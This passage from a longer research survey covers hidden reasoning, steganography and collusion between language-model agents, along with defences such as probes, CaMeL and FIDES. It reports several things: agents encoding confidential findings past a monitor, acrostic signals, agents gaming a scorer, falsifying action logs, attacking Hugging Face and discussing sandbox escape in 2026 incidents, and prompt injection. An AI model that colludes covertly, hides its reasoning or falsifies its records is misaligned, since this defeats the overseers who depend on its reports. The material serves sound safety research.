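The difference matters because only the chosen token goes back to the first layer for the next round. Unseen results also move forward through the cache, but each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. A long chain of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through written tokens at some point. An example is a shell game in which a ball is hidden under one of five cups and someone keeps rearranging them. Under a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, a model with a fixed number of layers cannot follow an arbitrarily long game without writing down where the ball is along the way.

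The size of the internal state measures storage, not capacity, since many of the numbers in it may vary together or have no effect on the output. The model also computes its cache from the text using fixed weights, so anyone with the same model and text could recompute it, apart from rounding. For that observer, the cache adds no information in Shannon's sense. The experiments measure how much the unseen state improves a model's accuracy, which cannot be converted into a rate in bits.

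### Computation over filler tokens

Researchers test for unseen reasoning by forbidding a model to reason in writing and placing a fixed string, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The string gives the model more positions at which to compute, but it contains no information about the answer because it is the same for every question.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced written reasoning with dots to test whether the benefit came from the extra computation alone, and the dots did not help. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 also did no better with such filler than when they answered immediately, but it showed that a model could learn to use filler. A small model with 34 million parameters, trained with filler on a puzzle about which numbers in a list add up, outperformed versions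 trained without filler for five times as many steps.

Many newer models benefit from filler tokens without any such training. Greenblatt (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. The model solved 45 per cent when it had to answer immediately and 51 per cent with filler. Repeating the problem several times had the same effect. The earliest model with a measurable gain from filler or repetition was Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, so the ability existed for well over a year before anyone reported it. Greenblatt notes that the gain may be limited to the arithmetic in these problems.

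Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on problems with five to seven nested operations and on multiplication of four-digit numbers. These are five of their results, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler:

| Model | Nested arithmetic, without filler | With filler | Multiplication, without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
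| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100% |

The largest gain, 30 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, is less reliable because that model's service did not let the researchers insert the filler themselves, which may have biased the result. The same caution applies to GPT-5.5. In Greenblatt's tests, however, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on similar arithmetic from 53 to 32 per cent, although repeating the problem raised it to 68.

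Filler could add almost nothing to GPT-5.5's results because the model solved nearly every problem without filler or written reasoning. GPT-5.2 had solved 23 per cent of the arithmetic problems and 33 per cent of the multiplications. Baherwani and colleagues could not control how each service ran its model, and they warn against using their figures to rank the models. But if the difference is even roughly right, it matters more to a monitor than the filler effect does, because the newer model needs no visible working for problems the older one often failed to solve.

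The same researchers also tested whether filler could help a model pursue a second goal. Claude Opus 4.5 had to multiply two numbers, but a standing instruction told it to withhold the answer if the product was odd. It obeyed in 33.5 per cent of such cases without filler and 44.5 per cent with it, and its multiplication was no less accurate with filler. Filler produced no significant gain with two conditions that were more complicated. Because the researchers supplied the second goal, the test shows that a model can do such work unseen but does not show that it does so unprompted.

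### What happens at the dots

Brauer and colleagues examined the internal vectors of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, another large open model, to find out what the models were computing over the filler dots. One type of question asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, such as those of tungsten and carbon. The researchers converted each vector into the tokens it most resembled and found one atomic number at the early dots, the other at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both atomic numbers usually appeared but the sum did not.

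To check that the model used these values, the researchers copied the cache entries for the dots from one run into a second. They used 500 pairs of questions with the same number to add but a different fact to recall. With 100 dots, copying raised the first run's answer from about 96th to about 11th in the second run's ranking of likely tokens. In 13 per cent of cases, the second run gave the first run's answer. The dots looked identical in both runs, so a reader of the text could not have noticed the change.

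In one of their multiplication tests, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler tokens from drawing on any earlier text, including the question. The filler still helped, so not all of its benefit comes from work on the question. They suggest the extra tokens may also change how the model distributes its attention.

Brauer and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance. A program listed the 50 tokens that stood out most in the vectors at the dots, and a second language model guessed from the list what the first had been computing. The better of the two models tried in this second role guessed correctly 82 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the task and the model under study. In 35 to 85 per cent of cases, the right values were already the top two on the list. Some of the second model's success came from context, such as the names of elements,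 but replacing the true numbers with random ones sharply reduced its accuracy.

This is good evidence that an auditor can read some computation that does not appear in the text. But the intermediate results in these tasks were easy to name, such as a number or a city, whereas an intention to deceive might not resemble any single token. The models had also not been trained to resist inspection. Finally, the method needs the full internal vectors, which outsiders cannot obtain for models such as Claude, Gemini or GPT.

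### Reasoning in vectors and passing caches

Some developers have built models that can reason without writing each step as a token. Baherwani and colleagues describe a 2024 design by Shibo Hao and colleagues that feeds the model's last internal vector back into the first layer in place of a token, so the model can take many steps without reducing each result to a single word. A 2025 design by Jonas Geiping and colleagues runs text through the same layers repeatedly. Yuntian Deng and colleagues instead gradually removed written steps during training, and their model still solved over half of a standard set of school maths problems with no visible reasoning.

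Companies have commercial reasons to pursue such designs. Baherwani and colleagues point out that shorter output can cost less to produce, and that competitors cannot train their own models on reasoning that never appears. They expect the leading companies to follow these incentives. A monitor for such a model would have to interpret vectors, because the intermediate steps would produce no text.

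Software can also pass the unseen state from one model to another. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies of the same model can use each other's caches directly, but different models generally need a learned translation. *Think Before You Speak* studies an intermediate case, pairs of Qwen3 models that differ in size but have caches of the same shape. Each layer of the receiving model receives the cache entries from the same layer of the sending model.

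A receiver can perform better with another model's cache without learning anything from it. If both models have read the same text, the receiver already has all the information, and the cache may only save it work. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) gives each model different evidence, so that neither has everything it needs. *Draft-KV* (2026) tests whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which cache it gets. If an unrelated cache helped just as much, the benefit could not come from the message.

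The operator builds these channels for communication, so they are not covert. They still bypass a monitor that reads only text, and an operator who wants to inspect the exchange has to record and interpret the caches. Ordinary services do not provide such a link. With a shared prompt cache, the receiving request gets essentially the numbers it would have computed anyway, and the only information that leaks is that a match occurred.

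### Encoded reasoning

Encoded reasoning is written reasoning whose real content differs from its apparent meaning. It is harder than hiding a finished message in ordinary prose, because the model must read its own hidden notes and use them for the next step. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) compared this ability with two simpler ones: hiding values given in the prompt, and reasoning in openly illegible notes. They call the disguised reasoning "steganographic reasoning" and use "encoded reasoning" for the illegible notes.

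The models had to answer an ordinary question while using inconspicuous features of the answer to keep track of a changing quantity, such as the position of the ball in the shell game. With instructions and examples, several leading models could accurately hide values they were given without arousing a monitor's suspicion. When they had to compute the values themselves, they got the first few right but did no better than chance on the rest. No model tracked the ball more accurately this way than when it answered with no reasoning. Schulz and colleagues conclude that the models had worked out the first few values internally and merely written them down.

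Encoded reasoning was also harder to train than hiding supplied values. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters learned to hide supplied values almost perfectly within about 100 steps. With encoded reasoning, it reached only 69 per cent accuracy after 760 steps, in a task where guessing would give 50. Training directly on correct examples worked better, but encoded reasoning still took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps to learn as hiding supplied values. In five of the 11 combinations of model and task, the model did not reach 95 per cent accuracy within the allotted training.

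In one clear exception, where the visible task itself consisted of many arbitrary choices, GPT-5.5 tracked a two-valued quantity through all 24 steps from instructions and examples alone. None of the other eight models did this. GPT-5.5's final answer was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent without reasoning. On a shorter version of this task, a much larger Qwen model learned encoded reasoning even though the researchers rewarded only the final answer, but they had already given it the code, so it did not have to invent one.

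The researchers also altered one hidden value partway through to check whether the successful models relied on their notes. Beyond the first three or four positions, no model recovered the correct sequence, and most carried the error forward, as expected if they were reading the notes. Schulz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that encoded reasoning is hard because the model must decode, compute, encode and write sensible text all at once, and that arbitrary choices help because they make the visible task very easy.

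Earlier evidence was weaker. The best result in the 2025 study *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* was tracking a two-valued quantity through a few updates. Schulz and colleagues tried to repeat it, and their results suggest that the small gain probably did not come from encoded reasoning. *NEST* concluded in February 2026 that language-model agents did not yet need monitoring for hidden reasoning. GPT-5.5's result weakens that conclusion for tasks full of arbitrary choices, and Schulz and colleagues note that agents make many such choices. The team knows of no case of encoded reasoning in a publicly released model.

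Training could accidentally give a model the ability to hide its reasoning. *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision*, from 2025, found that penalising certain wording in a model's reasoning can lead it to express the same reasoning in substitute terms. Schulz and colleagues reply that this reasoning remained legible. Baherwani and colleagues trained a model to solve two maths problems, with a monitor that penalised any work on the second problem during the first. The model never hid work on the second problem in its reasoning about the first. Deleting that reasoning slightly reduced the model's accuracy on the second problem, but replacing the reasoning with a single random token restored the accuracy.

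A model that fails a direct test of hidden reasoning may lack the ability, or the test may have failed to bring it out. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani and colleagues, December 2026) proposes looking for the ability through transfer, the effect that learning one task has on another. It aims to establish whether a given model can reason this way, so that developers can judge how far to trust what it writes.

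### A message in the pattern of steps

Written reasoning can also carry a message that plays no part in solving the problem. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) encoded such messages in the pattern of reasoning steps. Each step conveyed one bit by either showing a certain habit of reasoning or not. Four open models solved 500 maths problems and 198 difficult science questions, then rewrote their solutions to carry random messages of about four to six bits on average. The final answers stayed largely the same.

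Rewording is a standard defence against messages hidden in word choice, but it is meant to preserve the content, including the pattern of reasoning. After the same model had reworded the text, a receiver that knew which habit to look for recovered 89–99 per cent of the messages from the science questions and 30–86 per cent from the maths problems. For messages based on set phrases, recovery was 76–90 per cent on the science questions and 12–78 per cent on the maths problems. When the rewording model knew which habit carried the message and removed it, recovery on the science questions fell to 20–41 per cent across the three models tested.

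Zhou and May, not the models, devised this code. They chose the habit and supplied the message, and a separate step inserted the message into a finished solution. They showed that the message survives rewording, but did not test whether a monitor could tell the altered solutions from normal ones. They also chose the rate of one bit per step and did not determine the channel's capacity.

### How far monitors can rely on readable reasoning

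Tomek Korbak and 40 co-authors argued in 2025 that readable reasoning is a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. As Baherwani and colleagues summarise the argument, a model may misreport how it reached an easy answer, but it often has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. A monitor can read that plan before the model acts. Developers could lose this opportunity by penalising suspicious wording until the model stops writing it, or by adopting designs that reason in vectors instead of text.

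There is good evidence that models still need written reasoning for hard problems. When Zhou and May told three models to answer without it, accuracy fell by 20 to 33 percentage points on the science questions and by 28 to 43 on the maths problems. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, reports that leading models have little ability to control what they write while reasoning. Both findings describe models at one point in time, and GPT-5.5's arithmetic suggests that models can solve a growing set of problems without writing anything down. As that set grows, monitors that rely on readable reasoning become less effective.

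One reply to the more alarming results is that a model can do hidden computation without communicating anything. If a model adds two numbers over a row of dots, a second instance that received only the dots would learn nothing about the sum. The computation can affect the outside world only through an answer or a tool call, which a monitor can inspect. Brauer and colleagues add that an auditor with access to the model's internal vectors may still be able to see computation that a reader of the text cannot.

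The distinction is sound, but it offers limited reassurance. A monitor that sees only the final action misses the early warning that a written plan would have given. Unseen computation could also determine what to send through a visible channel, such as the single damaging bit that concerns Schroeder de Witt. The distinction no longer holds when operators let instances exchange caches, because the unseen state is then the message.

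Developers may be able to make reasoning more readable through training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an additional training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The reward does not depend on a monitor's verdicts, so the model is not directly rewarded for deceiving one. They tested this stage on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. The stage also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not become harder to monitor.

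## Collusion between models: experiments and incident reports

Model instances collude when they work together on something that their operator forbids or that harms someone else. To do so unnoticed, they need a channel that the operator does not watch or cannot interpret, a shared code, and a reason to use them. The code can be plain English if the operator does not read the channel.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition of collusion that a monitor can apply. Two or more agents collude if they have communicated, directly or through others, and all of them then take a harmful action. Ideally, the definition would also require that the communication caused the action, but checking this would mean rerunning events without the message, which is often impossible. Without this requirement, the definition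 could include two agents that discussed ordinary work and then misbehaved independently.

Under an older definition, from 2023, agents collude if they benefit at a victim's expense. Rose and colleagues object that language models may not have consistent preferences, which makes it unclear what would benefit them, whereas an operator can say which actions are harmful. They also count watching another agent's past actions as communication. This matters in markets, where competitors can see each other's prices. They cite a 2024 study in which prices set by language models ended up above the competitive level, although the models had not been instructed to collude.

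### From supplied codes to learned ones

In 2024, Sumeet Motwani and colleagues described the threat of secret collusion between language-model agents. According to Rose and colleagues, Motwani's team formally defined this threat and showed that leading models could hide information in natural-sounding text. In work released in 2024 and published in 2025, Yohan Mathew and colleagues then found that hidden messages could emerge without anyone asking for them, because the training rewarded the wrong thing.

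In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) explain how Mathew's team produced the effect. In some experiments, training changed the agents' weights. In others, the weights stayed fixed, but separate models studied labelled examples and rewrote the agents' instructions. In another 2026 study, researchers told the agents to invent a code and showed both the right answer after every round. Dineen and colleagues removed all of this help from outside the conversation to see whether two agents could still develop a code.

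### Learning a code from success and failure

In their simpler experiment, the sender saw a secret number from 0 to 3 and chose one of four summaries of the same inspection report. It was told to keep the number confidential and to maximise the team's score, but was not told how the score worked. The receiver read the summary and guessed the number. Both agents then learned only whether the guess was right, which is one bit of feedback.

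There are 24 ways to pair four numbers with four sentences, and any of them works if both agents use it. After 24 rounds, pairs of agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reached 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Six of the nine model pairings the researchers tested did better than chance.

The researchers then tested what the agents were learning from. They stopped 20 games between Sol agents after eight rounds, when accuracy was 54 per cent, and continued each game both with and without feedback. Accuracy rose to 88 per cent with feedback but only to 58 per cent without it. In another test, they erased one agent's memory of earlier rounds throughout the game. Accuracy fell to chance when the receiver had no memory and to 39 per cent when the sender had none.

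In the main experiment, a security company's agent knows which of four connections to a customer's network is malicious, but its instructions forbid it to reveal this. It writes the customer's agent a one-sentence update based on a public report that stays the same in every round. The customer's agent then blocks one connection. The two agents score as a team if that connection is the malicious one, so the security company's agent has a reason to reveal it.

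A third copy of Sol acts as the monitor. It compares each update with the public report and blocks anything that appears to disclose or encode confidential information, but it sees neither the finding nor the earlier rounds. In this experiment, the sender also sees which connection the receiver blocked, so it has more than one bit per round to learn from.

After 60 rounds, Sol receivers identified the malicious connection in 158 of 160 final tests across ten games, or 98.8 per cent. The monitor had approved every one of those updates. Dineen and colleagues do not convert this into bits, but by Smith's one-guess measure the leakage per message is

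$$L = \log_2 \frac{0.988}{0.25} \approx 1.98 \text{ bits},$$

out of a possible two. Those two bits are the entire confidential finding, which illustrates Schroeder de Witt's point that a small leak can be enough.

The table shows the results for five senders. Sol was the receiver and the monitor in every case. In the second column, an undelivered message counted as a wrong answer.

| Sender | Correct, with history | Correct, history removed | Correct, standard message | Messages delivered |
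|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 26.2% | 27.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 26.9% | 20.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 20.6% | 21.2% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 30.0% | 22.5% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 30.6% | 25.6% | 10.0% |

The controls indicate that the wording almost certainly carried the finding. When the researchers replaced Sol's update with one standard sentence, the receiver did little better or worse than chance. When they replaced it with an update the sender had written about a different finding, the receiver followed the replacement in all 160 tests. A receiver without its history could not interpret the original updates, but giving it the last eight rounds restored its accuracy to 95.6 per cent.

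The differences in wording could be slight. In one game, the updates for two of the findings differed mainly in whether the investigation team "remains assigned" or "continues investigating". Both phrases are innocuous, and someone who sees only one update has nothing to compare it with. A receiver without its history is like Anwar and colleagues' sentinel, a reader of similar ability that does not know the code.

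The monitor missed some problems, however. Forty-two of Sol's 160 final updates said that someone was already reviewing or investigating the logs, which the report did not support, and four updates by Sol or Terra spelled out the connection's name in the initials of their opening words. Excluding these and other doubtful cases left 228 updates by Sol and Terra. The receiver interpreted 220 of these correctly with its history and 63 without it. Stricter enforcement of the content rules would therefore not have stopped the leak. Dineen and colleagues did not test a monitor that remembered earlier messages and their outcomes, which would have had much of the receiver's advantage.

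### The models that failed

Luna's updates nearly always reached the receiver but conveyed no measurable information. Opus succeeded in three of its ten games. In one of these, the receiver could identify most of the findings without any history, so the code was fairly obvious. Nearly all of Sonnet's final updates failed the checks.

Dineen and colleagues suggest that some models may have crossed a capability threshold. The difference between Luna and its two stronger relatives supports this, but Sonnet's result does not. When Sonnet chose among ready-made sentences, a Sol receiver learned to interpret its choices with accuracy well above chance. Sonnet's failure in the main experiment was therefore due more to updates not getting through than to an inability to signal. When Sol was the sender and Sonnet the receiver, Sonnet made the same guess in every final test.

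The result also depends on the set-up. In an earlier version that allowed signalling, all seven pairs of Sol agents developed a code. In an earlier confidential version, which also used a different report, monitor and feedback to the sender, only two of 20 pairs did. The main experiment, which produced the 98.8 per cent result, was developed from that confidential version. Agents can therefore develop a covert channel under suitable conditions, but the success rate does not predict how often they would develop one in a company's systems. The study measured what the agents did and did not establish whether the senders planned a code or gradually repeated whatever wording had worked.

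Another Sol agent then reworded the final updates before they reached the receiver, which reduced accuracy from 98.8 to 45 per cent. But when it reworded every message from the first round onwards, all three pairs tested still learned to communicate, with final accuracy between 75 and 87.5 per cent. The rewording sometimes changed the facts, for example by changing a statement that logs were available to one that someone was reviewing them. In only ten of the 48 final tests in these games did the original and reworded messages state the same facts and neither go beyond the report. The receiver got nine of the ten right, but ten tests are too few to show how well faithful rewording would work.

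### Agreement between copies

Two copies of a model have the same weights, so they may choose the same code before they exchange any messages. Researchers call this tacit coordination. Dineen and colleagues tested it by asking separate copies of Sol, some as senders and some as receivers, to match four numbers with four sentences. The copies saw the sentences in different random orders and could not communicate.

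One column of the table shows how often the two roles agreed. The other shows how well a new receiver did before the first round of a game in which the sender used the code both roles favoured. Guessing would give 25 per cent in both columns.

| Subject of the sentences | Agreement in separate queries | Accuracy before the game |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 100% | 100% |
| Compass directions | 100% | 59.4% |
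| Times of day | 82.2% | 96.9% |
| Result of an inspection | 64.6% | 25.0% |

With weather, the copies put clear skies first and a thunderstorm last. The inspection sentences have no natural order, and a new receiver could not use them at all without feedback. The compass result shows that complete agreement in one setting may not carry over to another, even with the same model and sentences.

Separate copies of a model can also agree on much larger codes. With 64 sentences that combined time of day, weather and altitude, the copies agreed 90.6 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for guessing. A choice among 64 sentences can carry up to six bits. Before receiving any feedback, pairs of agents did about as well with 64 meaningless strings of letters, perhaps because both used alphabetical order.

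In these tests, the researchers asked the agents to coordinate and told them the rules. An agent in ordinary use would also have to guess that another agent was trying to signal, and about what. Dineen and colleagues cite other work in which separately prompted models chose similar schemes for hiding messages. This makes a shared code more plausible but does not explain why agents would use it.

Shared expectations can also hinder communication. When the researchers made the sender use a code that conflicted with the natural order of the weather sentences, the receiver got every answer wrong at first but had learned the code by the eighth round. With 64 sentences, a receiver given an unexpected code was still right only 3 per cent of the time after 24 rounds, partly because most of the sentences had not come up.

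### Detecting collusion from internal activity

If an update looks innocent to anyone without the right history, a monitor may do better to examine the models themselves. Rose and colleagues tested this on groups of four agents. In each of 50 scenarios, such as a hospital or military committee, the agents discussed and voted on a decision. In half the runs, the researchers told two agents to steer the vote towards a worse option and let them talk privately beforehand.

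The researchers then trained a linear probe to distinguish the internal vectors of colluding agents from those of honest ones. For each agent *j*, the probe gives a score $s_j$, which is higher if the agent's internal activity resembles that of the colluders in the training data. The monitor must then combine the four scores into one judgement about the group. It can use the highest score, or sort the scores from $s_{[1]}$ (highest) to $s_{[4]}$ (lowest) and compare the top two agents with the rest:

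$$S_{\text{split}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{[1]} + s_{[2]}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{[3]} + s_{[4]}\right).$$

If one agent scores 3 and the others 0, the highest score is 3 and the split is 1.5. If two agents score 1.5 and the others 0, the split is still 1.5 but the highest score is only 1.5. A monitor that uses only the highest score would be more likely to miss the second group. However, calculating the split requires knowing how many agents are colluding. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every group size and signal strength, and no method was best on all their tasks. Another of their methods measures how similar the agents' internal vectors are, which may change even if no single agent looks suspicious.

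The hardest test was a game of blackjack. One agent counted cards and used ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet more, using a code they had agreed on privately before the game. The researchers measured detection by the probability that a method scores a random colluding game higher than a random honest one. The best method reached between 0.99 and 1.00 on each of four open models, although the probes had been trained only on the committee discussions.

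A monitor that read only the table talk did much worse. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, told to look for suspicious behaviour, marked every game as collusive. Even with examples from the probes' training data, a Claude Sonnet monitor identified only 11 of the 20 games with collusion.

These figures probably overstate how well detection would work in practice. There were only 40 blackjack games, and the researchers picked the best method for each model after seeing the results, whereas an operator would have to choose one in advance. The colluding agents also had instructions and a private conversation that the honest agents lacked, so the probes may partly have detected those instructions. To reduce this problem, the researchers varied the names and wording. They also trained a probe to separate two random groups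 of honest agents, and it performed near chance. This makes incidental differences an unlikely explanation, but the probes could still have been responding to the instruction to collude.

Tests on unprompted collusion are therefore more informative. Rose and colleagues used environments built by other researchers. In one of them, the agents mentioned their coordination in only two of 229 colluding episodes. The probes transferred only partially. Rose and colleagues also cite a follow-up study in which the probes still ranked colluding agents well after the agents learned they were being monitored, but the share of colluders caught at a fixed alarm threshold could drop sharply.

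Operators who check a long conversation repeatedly face another problem, because every check is a new chance of a false alarm. Rose and colleagues propose keeping a running total of the evidence, *W*, which starts at 1. After each check, the monitor multiplies it by a number that averages at most 1 when nobody is colluding. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then guarantees that

$$\Pr\left(W \text{ ever reaches } 1/\alpha\right) \le \alpha.$$

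An operator who raises the alarm when *W* reaches 20 thus has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising it falsely, however many checks there are. However, the monitor usually needs more observations than a test whose length is fixed in advance. The guarantee also requires an accurate model of how honest agents score, which is hard to obtain for tasks unlike those in the training data.

Like other probes, these methods need access to the models' internal vectors. When agents from two companies talk to each other, each company may be able to inspect only its own agents.

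### The incidents of 2026

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that should have been separate exchanged messages through shared software during OpenAI evaluations, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a later exercise that tested the company's defences. During that exercise, agents in separate virtual machines communicated through shared hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*.

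In both cases, the channel lay in the infrastructure around the models, not in the neural networks. The agents could run programs, which let them store data and observe their surroundings in ways that a model confined to conversation cannot. They did not need to influence each other's calculations in a batch or hide a code in their answers.

The July incident is the strongest evidence so far that agents will find and use such a channel without being told to. Many of the agents that looked for one had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they shared an interest in getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Together, the agents achieved things that none could have managed alone.

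The agents may have learned the idea before July, however. OpenAI reports that agents had already exchanged notes through the same software in May, using access they all had rather than a security flaw. In Lampson's terms, this was a storage channel. The internal research model behind most of the July activity had trained while such exchanges were possible, so it could have learned then that looking for other agents was worthwhile.

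The agents made little use of hidden codes. They wrote mostly in abbreviated but readable English, and investigators could later read more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had an early warning in late June, when a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the software as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop, and the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not recognise how important the communication was, a problem that a better decoder would not have solved.

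METR found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, which matters for monitors that rely on transcripts. The transcripts were so long that METR delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. A small fraction of the activity was also missing from its data.

A further case came to light in September. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages on a public website over six weeks. They used 3,700 different names, but the number of agents may differ because an agent can invent a new name at any time.

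The exercise with separate virtual machines shows only that capable agents can find a way to communicate through shared hardware, even when software separates them. Gligor's 1993 guide had warned that such channels persist for as long as the hardware is shared. The exercise cannot measure how often agents would look for such a channel during ordinary work, because OpenAI had asked its strongest models to search for weaknesses in its containment, which gave them a reason to collude.

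## Tests of ways to confine an untrusted model

Designers of secure systems can remove a covert channel, reduce its capacity or audit its use. Researchers have tried all three on language models, mostly to stop outsiders who have hijacked an AI agent or taken over a server. They have rarely tested these methods against a model that is itself trying to leak information.

### Separate hardware and caches

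The agents in OpenAI's exercise ran in separate virtual machines but could still communicate because the machines shared hardware. An operator can remove such a channel by partitioning, which means giving each user separate hardware or a separate part of it. Sun and colleagues' replay showed that partitioning a prompt cache can add little overhead if the operator separates only private text. Partitioning processors is more expensive because a GPU reserved for one customer would often be partly idle.

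*PolicySniff* (2026) describes a leak between programs that share a GPU. An observing program times its own work on the GPU while an AI agent carries out a fixed task, and uses the timings to infer which rule the agent has in its cached instructions. The paper also examines a defence that leaves this channel open but moves the rule out of the model. A trusted external program, called a broker, holds the rule and decides whether to allow an action, so the computation that the observer measures no longer involves the rule. This works for a fixed set of actions, but not for tasks in which the model must process the secret itself, such as summarising a confidential contract.

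Software can close some channels on shared machines. The Batch Isolation Checker can prove that a model does not mix users' data, and batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of batch size on an answer, but neither affects how long the answer takes.

### Information-flow control for AI agents

An AI agent that reads email may receive a message containing an attacker's instructions, such as an order to forward the user's files. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An agent that follows the instructions is like Lampson's untrusted service, because it has legitimate access to confidential data but now acts for the attacker.

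Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the agent acts. Debenedetti and colleagues applied it to agents in a 2025 system called CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second extracts facts from untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan, labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels before every tool call. An instruction hidden in an email may corrupt a fact that the second model extracts, but it never reaches the model that writes the plan.

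According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark and performed comparably on its simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model react to what it finds. When data from two sources mix, the result gets the stricter combination of their labels. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both.

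Strict labelling soon leaves an agent unable to act, because everything the planning model writes inherits the labels of everything it has read. FIDES therefore stores sensitive or untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text, or have an isolated model answer a question about the text in a restricted format. For example, to decide whether to create a calendar entry, the planning model needs only a yes or no on whether an email asks for a meeting.

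The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate runs. The researchers corrected the attack counts by hand where the benchmark had misjudged an outcome.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
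| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The checks stopped every attack, whichever agent used them. FIDES makes the checks less disruptive, but it still completed only 50 per cent of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 84 per cent for the unprotected agent. Some of the loss occurred because the model mishandled variables. Using o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent, and current models might do better still. Other losses are unavoidable, since many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is meant to prevent.

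The guarantee covers only direct flows, in which confidential data enters something that an outsider can read. Someone who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the data that influenced those choices. Costa and colleagues exclude these indirect flows, along with leaks through timing and the length of network packets. They considered requiring noninterference, but that would in effect stop an agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after using one that might read confidential data.

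CaMeL's developers examined indirect leaks in more detail. According to *PolicySniff*'s summary of their analysis, an outsider can learn a secret if the agent contacts an external website only when the secret has a certain value. An error can also reveal a secret by changing which visible actions follow. CaMeL's strict mode handles both cases by also labelling actions that depend on a confidential condition. A third example needs a clock, which CaMeL does not give to its plans. None of this covers the hardware the models run on.

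Small leaks can add up over many runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that most information-flow systems let at least one bit leak per run, because an observer can see whether the program finishes. Agents often retry after a failure, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how each of CaMeL's retries can reveal more, since confidential data may affect whether a policy blocks an attempt. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to give strong guarantees.

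The attacks in the AgentDojo tests came from hostile text, and Costa and colleagues assume that the models themselves are trustworthy. FIDES's checks do not rely on the model being trustworthy, so they should also stop a planning model that tries to send a confidential file to the wrong person. But such a model could encode a message in the order of its tool calls, and FIDES does not track that kind of information flow.

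### Answers from a short list

The restricted answers in FIDES resemble an older proposal for confining a powerful AI. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, suggested a low-bandwidth oracle, which may answer only by choosing from a short list. As with Lampson's bill, a choice among eight answers conveys at most three bits, far too few for a manipulative argument or a harmful computer program.

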